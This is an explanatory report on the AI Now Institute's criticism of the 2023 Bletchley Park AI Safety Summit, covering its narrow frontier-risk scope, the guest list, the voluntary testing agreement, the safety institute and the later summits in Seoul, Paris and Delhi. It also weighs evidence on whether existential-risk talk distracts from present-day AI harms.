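# AI Now's criticism of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park

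## What was the Bletchley Park summit, and what is the AI Now Institute?

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The British government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the English estate where Alan Turing and other codebreakers cracked the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union attended, along with executives of the leading AI companies, academics, and representatives of civil society groups such as charities, unions, campaign groups and research institutes. The governments signed a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, and some of them agreed with the companies to test new AI models before release.

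The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI and the industry behind it, was one of the civil society guests. Its executive director, Amba Kak, used the occasion to criticise the summit, and many other campaigners and researchers criticised it from outside. Whether they were right depends largely on what the government set out to do and what it achieved.

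### Why the government called a summit

In the summer of 2023, some months after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had made AI a public subject, the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, decided to hold the summit. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained the timing to MPs six days after it ended, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, its best model at the time, and Clifford expected the company and its rivals to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. Capability had risen with spending, but nobody, including a model's makers, could predict what a particular model would be able to do, and by default a very wide range of people would be able to use it. The government wanted countries to be talking before those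 models arrived.

Sunak made the public case a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and help criminals with fraud and cyber-attacks, and that humanity might lose control of AI altogether. This last danger is an existential risk, a term for the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Sunak called it unlikely, said that some experts thought it would never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it. He argued that a government still had to act because the consequences would be so grave and the developers themselves had given serious warnings.

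Sunak proposed testing the models, because only the companies were checking their own products and he did not want to leave them "marking their own homework". He did not propose a law. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", since nobody could write sensible rules for something they did not yet understand. He had been more enthusiastic about regulation in the summer, when, according to LBC's *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit*, he wanted Britain to become the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". He was also open about wanting the jobs and investment he expected leadership in safety to bring.

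### What the summit covered

The UK government's introductory paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), said the summit would focus on frontier AI, which it defined as very capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The scope also included narrow AI, which is built for a single task, where it could be comparably dangerous. The definition of frontier AI is relative to the most advanced models of the time and sets no fixed threshold for ability or computing power, so a model that counts as frontier AI one year may not count the next. In November, the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) acknowledged that not everyone accepted the term.

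The organisers focused on two kinds of frontier AI risk. The first was misuse, such as using a model to prepare a biological attack, break into computer systems or interfere with critical infrastructure. The second was loss of control, where an advanced system acts against the values and intentions its makers tried to give it.

The UK government left misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation to other efforts. Internationally, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the Hiroshima process of the G7 group of rich democracies were already working on AI's other risks, and for domestic work the government pointed to its white paper on AI regulation. It said it did not mean to play these problems down, only to avoid duplicating work, and that it had chosen the harms most likely to appear at the frontier.

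The summit's scope was narrower than officials' own definition of AI safety. In the same paper, they defined it as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic, and whether they affect one person or the whole world. A discriminatory hiring tool is a safety problem under that definition. When MPs asked Clifford whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk, he said he thought it was. He also told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that there was a broad range of views on how far bias and unequal economic effects counted as safety issues, and that the summit had not settled the matter. The narrow scope was therefore a decision about one meeting's agenda, and much of the later dispute is about whether it was a good decision.

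### The two days

The UK government had planned for around 100 participants. About 150 attended over the two days, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). For everyone else there were online question sessions and preparatory events with bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute.

The official programme, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists eight roundtables for the first day. Four dealt with risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. The last of these covered election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality, so it included some topics that the scope paper had assigned to other forums. In the other four, participants discussed what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should each do.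 China took part throughout the day.

On the second day the organisers split the meeting in two. Sunak chaired a small session on safety testing with company executives, a few outsiders and what Clifford called "like-minded" governments. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, led a track for ministers from all 28 countries, including China. They mainly discussed a planned scientific report, but also disinformation and deepfakes in elections. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a record of that day's roundtables, describes these as risks "already materialising".

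Some press reports suggested that China had refused to sign up to testing. Clifford told MPs there had been no disagreement, because the organisers had never meant to include China in the session on testing. He said the testing would be intrusive and touch on national security, so they wanted countries with a long record of security co-operation. He added that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, so there was little to negotiate.

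### The Bletchley Declaration

All 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the declaration on the first day. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration has no legal force. Clifford described it to MPs as a communiqué that conveyed "the sense of the countries" and created no formal obligations.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories began with AI already used in housing, employment, transport, education, health and justice, and stated that it poses significant risks there. They listed human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and deceptive content among the issues that need attention. They called all of these issues "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". They did not sort the risks into near-term and long-term ones,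 although commentators often read the text that way.

The Bletchley Declaration turns to frontier AI only after this, citing "particular safety risks" from deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. It expresses most concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and AI that amplifies disinformation. It sees potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and calls it "especially urgent" to understand these risks better. It does not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

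The governments used strong language about both groups of risks but undertook to do different things about them. They welcomed other bodies' efforts on everyday harms, but resolved to "intensify and sustain" their own co-operation on frontier risks. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier dangers and to develop national policies in proportion to them, with more transparency from companies and better tools for testing. They asked developers of frontier AI to accept a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but wrote nothing about competition or the market power of AI companies.

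### Testing, a new institute, a report and more summits

The agreement with the companies came out of Sunak's session on the second day. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union joined it. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford counted nine, presumably treating the two Google entries as one. The participants agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models, both before release (pre-deployment testing) and after, for abilities that could threaten national security or public safety or do significant harm to society.

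Clifford gave two reasons why governments needed to be involved in testing. First, OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, which he thought responsible, but a private company does not know enough about the worst biological and cyber threats to test for them properly. Second, OpenAI had no serious rival at the time. With competitors close behind, a developer would lose a month of sales for every month of testing. The companies made a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law enforces, and Clifford said openly that in theory they could "walk away from it tomorrow". The British testers wanted access to the models in the form the public would get, and had not asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up the model itself. The value of the companies' promise became one of the main points of dispute.

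Britain's contribution was the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had announced in his October speech. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up that spring under the investor Ian Hogarth. According to its founding paper, the institute would evaluate advanced models, do safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its early evaluations were to cover four areas: abilities useful to attackers, effects on society such as bias and loss of privacy, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control. It would not be a regulator, certify any model as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

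Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, told MPs that the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next. The government promised to maintain the 2024–25 funding level each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is now part of the Cabinet Office and says its funding is £66 million a year.

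Sunak also proposed the scientific report, an idea he took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, agreed to chair it. Each country at the summit would nominate an expert to an advisory panel, and Clifford wanted academics without large commercial interests. The report was to summarise existing research on what advanced AI can do and the risks it carries, without recommending policy.

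Finally, the governments agreed to meet again. South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France would host a full one after a year. Britain and South Korea co-hosted the first in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* (2024). The participants at Bletchley Park also left some harder proposals for later meetings. Several thought the voluntary commitments would eventually have to become law. Another suggestion was that governments might, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe.

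### The AI Now Institute

Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI, and Meredith Whittaker, who then worked at Google, founded AI Now in 2017. It was based at New York University for its first years and has been an independent organisation since mid-2022. In 2023 Kak was its executive director and Sarah Myers West its managing director; they are now co-executive directors. In late 2021 Kak, West and Whittaker went to advise the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American agency for competition and consumer protection. Kak and West were in their last month there when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

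The AI Now Institute says that it takes no money from corporate donors and is funded by foundation grants. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a profile on a conservative website that tracks advocacy groups, cites the institute's funding page and lists five supporters as of June 2024: the Ford and Mozilla foundations, the Open Society Foundations, and two organizations set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Luminate and the Omidyar Network. The profile also lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind as earlier funders, so the institute has not always refused industry money.

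The best statement of AI Now's position before the summit is its April 2023 report, *AI Now 2023 Landscape* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), which urged policymakers to confront the technology industry's power directly. The institute's summary of the report includes the heading "There is no AI without Big Tech". Kak and Myers West argue that the largest companies hold the richest data about people's behaviour and own the computing power that everyone else has to rent, which makes AI start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The companies also benefit, they say, from talk of a race with China, because it leads governments to see them as national assets and hesitate to restrain them.

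Kak and Myers West wanted companies to be required to show that their products do no harm before the public is harmed, much as drug makers must. They were wary of audits and other third-party checks because, they argued, these shift the job of finding harms away from the company that causes them. AI Now took this position on outside testing almost seven months before Sunak announced his agreement with the developers.

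The government's list of confirmed attendees, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes AI Now among 46 organisations from academia and civil society. Kak attended both days. On the second, she spoke to the government leaders and company executives in the smaller meeting, as she recorded in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023).

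## Who criticised the summit, and were the right people invited?

Before Kak spoke to the leaders on 2 November, AI Now had signed two joint statements about the summit, and Kak had been listed on the programme of a rival event. Different coalitions wrote the statements, and their aims differed.

### Four days of criticism

The first statement was an open letter to Sunak on Monday 30 October. Three organisations coordinated it: the TUC, the federation of British trade unions; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed, among them American and European union confederations, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and AI Now. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* names two signatories who had been close to government: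 Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had been interim chair of another official advisory board.

The letter's signatories told Sunak that the summit was a "missed opportunity". They said it had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI" and that its involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". They wanted those communities to have an "equal seat at the table", both at Bletchley Park and in the work that followed, but did not ask for any particular law. The letter's coordinators were blunter with the press. Kate Bell of the TUC said the future of AI should not be left to "tech bros and politicians". Cantwell-Corn objected to the "domination of AI policy by narrow interests" in Connected by Data's announcement of the letter, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech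 and a “missed opportunity”*.

That afternoon a campaign group called The Citizens held a livestreamed counter-event. Its announcement, *The People's AI Summit*, listed speakers including Kak; Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who works on auditing algorithms; Cori Crider, a lawyer and co-founder of the campaign group Foxglove; and Gale Anne Hurd, a producer of *The Terminator*. The Citizens wrote of "Big Tech baddies" and aimed AI-generated advertisements at people around Bletchley Park, accusing Sunak of letting technology platforms control him. The campaigners wanted binding regulation immediately, especially of AI on social media before the 2024 elections. Crider complained that no regulators were attending. The official guest list doesn't show whether she was right, because it names governments without their departments or agencies.

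On 1 November, some of the summit's guests issued a communiqué. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reported that 11 organisations signed it, but the Center for Democracy & Technology's (CDT's) *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) lists seven organisations and five individuals. The organisations are the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, CDT, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, REAL ML and Responsible AI UK. The individuals, all at American universities and research institutes, are Raji, Camille François, Alondra Nelson, Chinasa Okolo and Marietje Schaake.

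As well as seats at the summit, these signatories wanted governments to enforce the laws that already applied to AI and then pass new ones. The new laws would require independent testing at every stage of development and use, settle who is liable when things go wrong, give injured people a way to seek redress and let regulators impose sanctions. The signatories preferred enforceable rules to voluntary measures, and pointed to medicine, cars and aircraft as industries where safety rules had helped innovation. They also borrowed a phrase from Sunak, writing in the communiqué that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework".

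The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is the most surprising signatory of the communiqué. It is a British think tank that works on extreme risks, which the open letter's signatories thought took up too much of the summit. It could sign because the communiqué called for regulation of "the full range of risks" and presented action on current harms as groundwork for dealing with later ones. The demand for enforceable law therefore came from people on both sides of the argument about which risks matter most.

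The next day Kak spoke only for AI Now, and she was more confrontational than the communiqué, since executives from some of the companies she was criticising were in the room. She spoke about the concentration of power, meaning the control of AI's data, computing power, talent and capital by a few companies. She told the meeting that she was one of "woefully few civil society voices" present and that people who represent public interests should drive the conversation. She hoped the meetings in Korea and France would include a broader range of people and be "designed to contest, rather than reinforce, concentration of power".

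Others criticised the summit from the other direction. TIME's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) describes a small protest outside the gates by Pause AI, a group that wanted developers to temporarily stop training models more powerful than GPT-4. That demand went further than anything on the summit's agenda.

### Seats, laws, rights or power

Unions had a practical reason to want a place at the summit, since they get results by negotiating. Computer Weekly reported that at a forum in London the day before, Mary Towers of the TUC argued that agreements between unions and employers were the ideal way to govern AI at work, because the two sides can adapt them to each workplace and change them quickly as the technology changes.

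CDT was more concerned about the agenda. Its chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, told Scientific American that the summit's narrow focus might distract policymakers from the ways AI already affected people's rights. Good laws would have addressed that concern regardless of who attended.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, thought that even a broader list of risks might be a mistake. She did not attend the summit, although her company did. She was troubled by how willingly the companies had signed up to a risk-based approach, there and at similar events that week. Regulators who begin with risks ask what a technology might do badly and sort the answers into categories. Mitchell wanted them to begin by asking how to protect people's rights.

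Okolo, who had signed the communiqué, also favoured a rights-based approach. She told Scientific American that the summit's discussions of frontier models left out the harm done to data labellers, the workers who prepare the material that models learn from. Their case illustrates Mitchell's point, because the harm occurs while a company is building the model, and even a thorough safety test of the finished product would miss it.

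Mitchell thought her approach could also suit the companies, since governments would set the goals and developers would help work out how to meet them. AI Now objected mainly to the companies' power, which left less room for compromise. It argued that the people at the summit define what safety means, that their definition shapes the rules governments write, and that those rules favour the same people, who come to the next meeting stronger. Kak questioned the definition in her written reaction to the testing agreement, asking "safety for whom?" She made the rest of the argument to TIME, calling the summit a reflection of "industry capture" and predicting that regulation on the industry's terms would entrench its interests.

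The guest list is evidence only about the first step, and by the official account the summit's scope determined the guest list, rather than the other way round. The government had limited the summit to frontier AI by late September, when, according to Tech Monitor, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was already criticising the decision. Clifford announced the plan for the guests in early October, arguing that a summit on frontier risk should invite the companies building the most powerful models. AI Now can still be right, but only if the companies had influenced ministers before any invitations were sent. That is plausible, since Sunak cited the developers' own warnings as a reason to act, but it needs evidence other than the guest list.

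### Who was on the list

The UK government listed 120 participants besides Britain. Academia and civil society made up the largest group, with 46 entries, followed by industry with 40, governments with 27, and international bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD with seven. Industry was a minority, with a third of the entries, though the list counts organisations rather than people.

The 46 are a mixed group, though. Seventeen are universities or parts of universities, and Oxford appears three times under different names. Another is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder that Clifford chaired. Few of the 46 campaign on behalf of people affected by AI, and none is a trade union.

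The group is lopsided by region, with 21 American organisations and 13 British ones making up about three-quarters of the total. Of the other 12, three are Canadian, two are Chinese and two come from elsewhere in Europe. One is African, the African Commission on Human and People's Rights, and one is Latin American, the National University of Córdoba in Argentina. Industry was less concentrated but still heavily American. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States. The governments were the most varied group, with three from Africa, although Brazil was the only one from Latin America.

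Vidushi Marda, who attended for REAL ML and lives in Bangalore, made this objection at the time. She asked TIME why, if the conversation was truly global, civil society came mostly from the United States and Britain. She was right about the numbers. She also said that most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". This complaint is more serious, because inviting more people would not fix it. The timing supports her. The government announced the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's main text, at the start of the first day, so the governments had agreed it before the guests discussed anything.

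Other groups also felt left out. In a Commons debate a week after the summit, the Labour MP Kevin Brennan asked why there was no place for the creative industries, and Scottish National Party MPs asked the same about the devolved governments, according to the official record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Ekaterina Almasque, a venture capitalist, had told Tech Monitor that start-ups should be at the summit. A post on the LSE blog contrasted Sunak's talk of a "truly global" expert panel with his decision to invite only a few countries.

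### The organisers' reply

The organisers' first answer was that they had wanted a small meeting. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported Clifford as saying that the invitation list would be far shorter than for a conference like the UN climate talks, because the venue was small and the discussion had to be tightly focused. He planned a roughly even split between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. Donelan told the Commons that in two days of strategic discussion "not everybody could be engaged", that AI was not a devolved matter, and that ministers had met the creative industries separately.

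This argument has some merit, because a hundred people can have a conversation that a thousand cannot. But the meeting ended up 50% larger than Clifford had planned, and inviting one more person, a trade unionist, probably wouldn't have spoiled the discussion. Some of the summit's supporters seem to have agreed. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, and Russ Shaw, the head of London Tech Advocates, told Computer Weekly that they wanted more involvement from unions and other communities in future.

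The second answer was that the government had consulted widely beforehand. The British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* describes its private roundtable on 12 October as one of four official preparatory events. The other hosts were the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The UK government counted 24 events in all, including sessions with investors and think tanks, and said ministers had attended most of them. Participants raised concerns about bias, disinformation and job losses, and some warned that complicated rules would favour the largest companies.

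This was real consultation, but it does not resolve the main complaints. The government described the partnerships as a way to hear "the widest range of domestic voices", which left out civil society in India and Kenya. No union or campaign group hosted any of the four official events. The government had also settled the summit's scope before the British Academy met. It may still have adjusted the agenda. Kak told TIME that the summit seemed to have shifted late on towards nearer-term risks, which she welcomed. Nobody has shown whether the consultation, the campaigners or other governments caused any such shift.

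Emran Mian gave a third answer when Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked him about organisations that felt left out. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that some reporting had been "slightly overdone", and that the published list of civil society guests did not fit the idea that the summit was about only one kind of risk. He was right about the list, which included AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute as well as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which are known for their warnings about extreme risks. Critics also spoke at the summit. Kak addressed the leaders, and Schaake reported back from the roundtable on AI's integration into society. The open letter's phrase, "selective and limited", was fair, but Open Rights Group's claim that the government had excluded "critical expert and activist voices" was too sweeping.

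Ciaran Martin, a professor of public management, defended the event more broadly in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*. He argued that the alternative was no summit, rather than a better one. He may be right about the summit as a whole, but his argument does not explain why its civil society guests came so overwhelmingly from two countries.

### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

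The small virtual summit in Seoul was unlikely to give Kak the room she had hoped for, and much of the engagement again took place beforehand. techUK hosted one such event, with Donelan and a panel that included the interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute. In early 2026, the AI Now Institute wrote that the second day of these summits had consistently been devoted to closed meetings between governments and industry, with a "vanishingly small minority" of civil society present.

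France gave outsiders a more formal role in 2025. According to Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, it set up a steering committee and working groups that included them, but the groups' influence varied and access to the main summit was restricted.

The Delhi summit in February 2026 was open to the public. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts attendance at 600,000, about 4,000 times that at Bletchley Park. India also put civil society sessions on the main programme. Gupta (2026), in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, found that government bodies were organising about 40 per cent of the 793 public events, and companies and industry associations another 35 per cent. That left about 200 for everyone else, far more than the whole programme at Bletchley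 Park.

Access to decision-makers did not grow in the same way. Company heads had their own roundtable and a place in the leaders' plenary, while Gupta found no session of similar standing for civil society or labour. Hickok and colleagues report that the organisers excluded civil society entirely on the day the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke to heads of state and senior executives. They call the general pattern a "participation paradox", in which civil society is increasingly invited to speak on panels but has little part in setting the agenda or making decisions. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India’s AI Impact Summit* therefore asked for civil society to have a place where governments negotiate and draft the official texts. Marda had run into the same problem in 2023.

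AI Now had doubts about the Delhi summit before it began. With the Aapti Institute and The Maybe, it launched a series called "Reframing Impact". The opening essay questioned whether civil society should engage with the summits, given that campaigns against the industry were strongest at national and local level. It gave Bletchley Park some credit because that summit, though about future dangers, had provoked a heated debate about existing harms. The series later included twelve interviews with critics of the industry, among them AI Now's co-founder Meredith Whittaker and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru.

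In *Beyond Impact Lingo*, published in March, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) wrote that the Delhi summit had put "spectacle over meaningful impact" and that governments and companies had made vague commitments, mostly about getting more people to use AI. They noted that the organisers had adopted much of the critics' language, such as "democratization" and "accountability", without the substance. They wanted campaigners to keep using those words, demand evidence for the claims and build coalitions around projects that communities already run, but did not recommend a boycott.

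The Delhi summit suggests that wider invitations are not enough, which fits AI Now's view that the balance of power matters more than the number of guests. It also makes Bletchley Park look somewhat better. *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, a retrospective in India's Deccan Herald, calls the 2023 summit "undoubtedly an exclusive affair", but also the closest the series has come to concrete government commitments and to bringing AI's advocates face to face with their critics. Kak was one of very few civil society voices in the leaders' session, but the ministers and executives she was criticising were there to hear her.

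## Did attention to extreme risks push present-day harms aside?

Part of Kak's message to the ministers and executives concerned AI already in use. In her written reaction to the testing agreement, she warned that "we cannot give the present a clean chit" and asked what would happen to products already affecting jobs, privacy and the information people receive. Her question "safety for whom?" was partly about how AI should be tested. She argued that laboratory tests were not enough, because evaluators also need to look at where organisations use AI and on whom.

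She took two examples from Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, who had spoken about AI the day before: an elderly person denied health-care coverage, and someone wrongly imprisoned because of facial recognition. Harris called such risks existential. That is hardly an exaggeration for the person imprisoned, but Sunak had used the idea to describe risks to humanity as a whole. Calling both kinds of risk existential does not help a government decide how much time to give each.

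Kak and Myers West made the case to a wider audience the same month in an Atlantic essay, *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* (2023). They complained that discussions of AI were often far removed from how people use it, and wrote that AI already posed economic and physical threats, which fell hardest on the most vulnerable. Two weeks after the summit, Ahmed (2023) gave further examples in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*. People had lost their state benefits and fallen into financial turmoil because of faulty systems, and refugees had been denied asylum because their testimony was mistranslated.

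Critics argue, roughly, that ministers and officials have limited time and money for AI and spent it at Bletchley Park on speculative dangers. Meanwhile, the critics say, present-day harms, meaning damage from AI systems already in use, went without rules despite years of evidence. This argument assumes that governments would have done more about the documented harms if they had heard less about extinction, a causal step that critics seldom spell out.

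People were already divided over this question before the summit. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but many AI policy specialists objected strongly. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the result as a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people worried about AI's existing effects and people worried about its future ones.

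### What the organisers said

The government's main defence was that other forums were already dealing with everyday harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues support this defence in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), arguing that international meetings concentrate on global problems, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he is not a neutral party. The comparison would be stronger if Sunak had called his meeting a summit on frontier AI rather than AI safety, which his own officials defined to include harm to a single person.

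The existence of other forums also does not show that they got the same attention. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the summit's biggest achievement was to put AI safety on the international agenda, and that in the summer he would have been happy with that as the main outcome. At the same hearing, Mian said that Sunak and Donelan had both given the summit "a massive amount of time". This supports the critics' first premise, because a prime minister's time is scarce and the organisers themselves thought attention was worth winning.

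Clifford and Mian had a better reply to the claim that the summit dealt only with the distant future. Clifford said he rejected the split between long-term and short-term risks because 12 months is a long time in AI and he expected very powerful models within the year. Mian said the division between campaigners on present-day risks and companies worried about existential ones had been "massively oversold", and that the companies also did a lot of work on bias and transparency.

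Researchers from the new AI Safety Institute opened each of the summit's roundtables with a presentation, including one on bias and social harms. It showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when it received cues that the person asking was working class. Clifford told MPs about it to rebut reports that the organisers had excluded the subject. He said it was "semantics" whether this was a safety question, but that most people in the room thought it needed to be dealt with in the next generation of models.

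The demonstration disproves the claim that nobody at the summit discussed discrimination. It also weakens the government's reason for leaving bias to others, because it showed a frontier model treating people differently by class. The organisers could have included such bias in the testing without going beyond frontier AI. But when Clifford described the testing agreement to the same MPs, he said it was for "the most extreme risks".

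Kak accepted part of the organisers' case. She welcomed the late widening of the agenda, then told TIME that the main lesson of the Bletchley Declaration was the need to deal with the near term, which was "not disconnected from the long-term". She was therefore not arguing that governments had to choose between the two.

The claim that present-day harms "went without rules" also needs qualifying. Clifford said that Microsoft and Google knew their duties under existing law well, and in the civil society communiqué, AI Now and its co-signatories had asked governments to enforce laws that already applied to AI. Sunak was not offering new laws against extreme risks either. Those risks did get an institute with £100 million, a scientific report and two further summits, and the critics can fairly complain that present-day harms got nothing comparable.

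### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

In 2016, a year before she co-founded AI Now, Kate Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo suggested in *Nature* that fear of AI might divert resources. The best test of this idea so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States.

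Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

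On a five-point scale, the frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12-point increase could easily be due to chance. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and that immediate harms were more likely.

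In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, so some striking results were likely by chance alone. Under the stricter standard they applied to account for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance, and it did not appear again in the third, larger experiment. But the third experiment included only Americans, and the second was the only one with British participants, so the researchers never repeated the test in the country that hosted the summit.

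On the whole, the experiments count against the idea that people can worry about only one thing at a time. They do not settle the argument about Bletchley Park, because Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines, not how ministers spend their time or what officials fund. Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the effect on institutions, funding and regulators as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

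There is less evidence that attention to extreme risks led governments to neglect present-day harms. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, and their best examples are American. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed in the week of the summit, covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous models. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues add that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, judging by Google searches and continued funding for organisations that work on it.

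These examples show that politicians can act on present-day harms while others are talking about extinction, but not what those politicians would have done without such talk. Swoboda and colleagues also acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about today's systems might focus on removing bias from training data, while one worried about existential risk might think that work ineffective.

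### How bias dropped off the agenda

The institutions that came out of the summit are a more direct test, and they provide more evidence for the critics. At first, both the institute and the scientific report covered social harms. On the summit's second day, the UK government promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control. The government also mentioned tools for finding bias in training data.

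That promise lasted 15 months. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had succeeded Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement or the demonstration about social class. If he was right, bias had never mattered as much to the institute as the government suggested in 2023.

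In a letter to the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of tackling discrimination, and its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that businesses adopt AI responsibly. He was applying the government's 2023 argument about other forums to programmes within one ministry. Kyle did not say how much money either programme had, or whether anyone there would test the leading companies' models for bias, as the institute had planned to.

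Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that a government agency had dropped its focus on bias in AI, according to The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf (2025), responded by warning against the use of frontier models in defence and did not mention bias. She said the models have security flaws of their own and that an enemy might extract sensitive data from them.

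The new priorities, though, included present-day harms such as fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and Kyle set up a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse. Crime and national security replaced discrimination among the institute's priorities. The critics were right that discrimination was a low priority for the government, but talk of extinction does not seem to have been the main reason.

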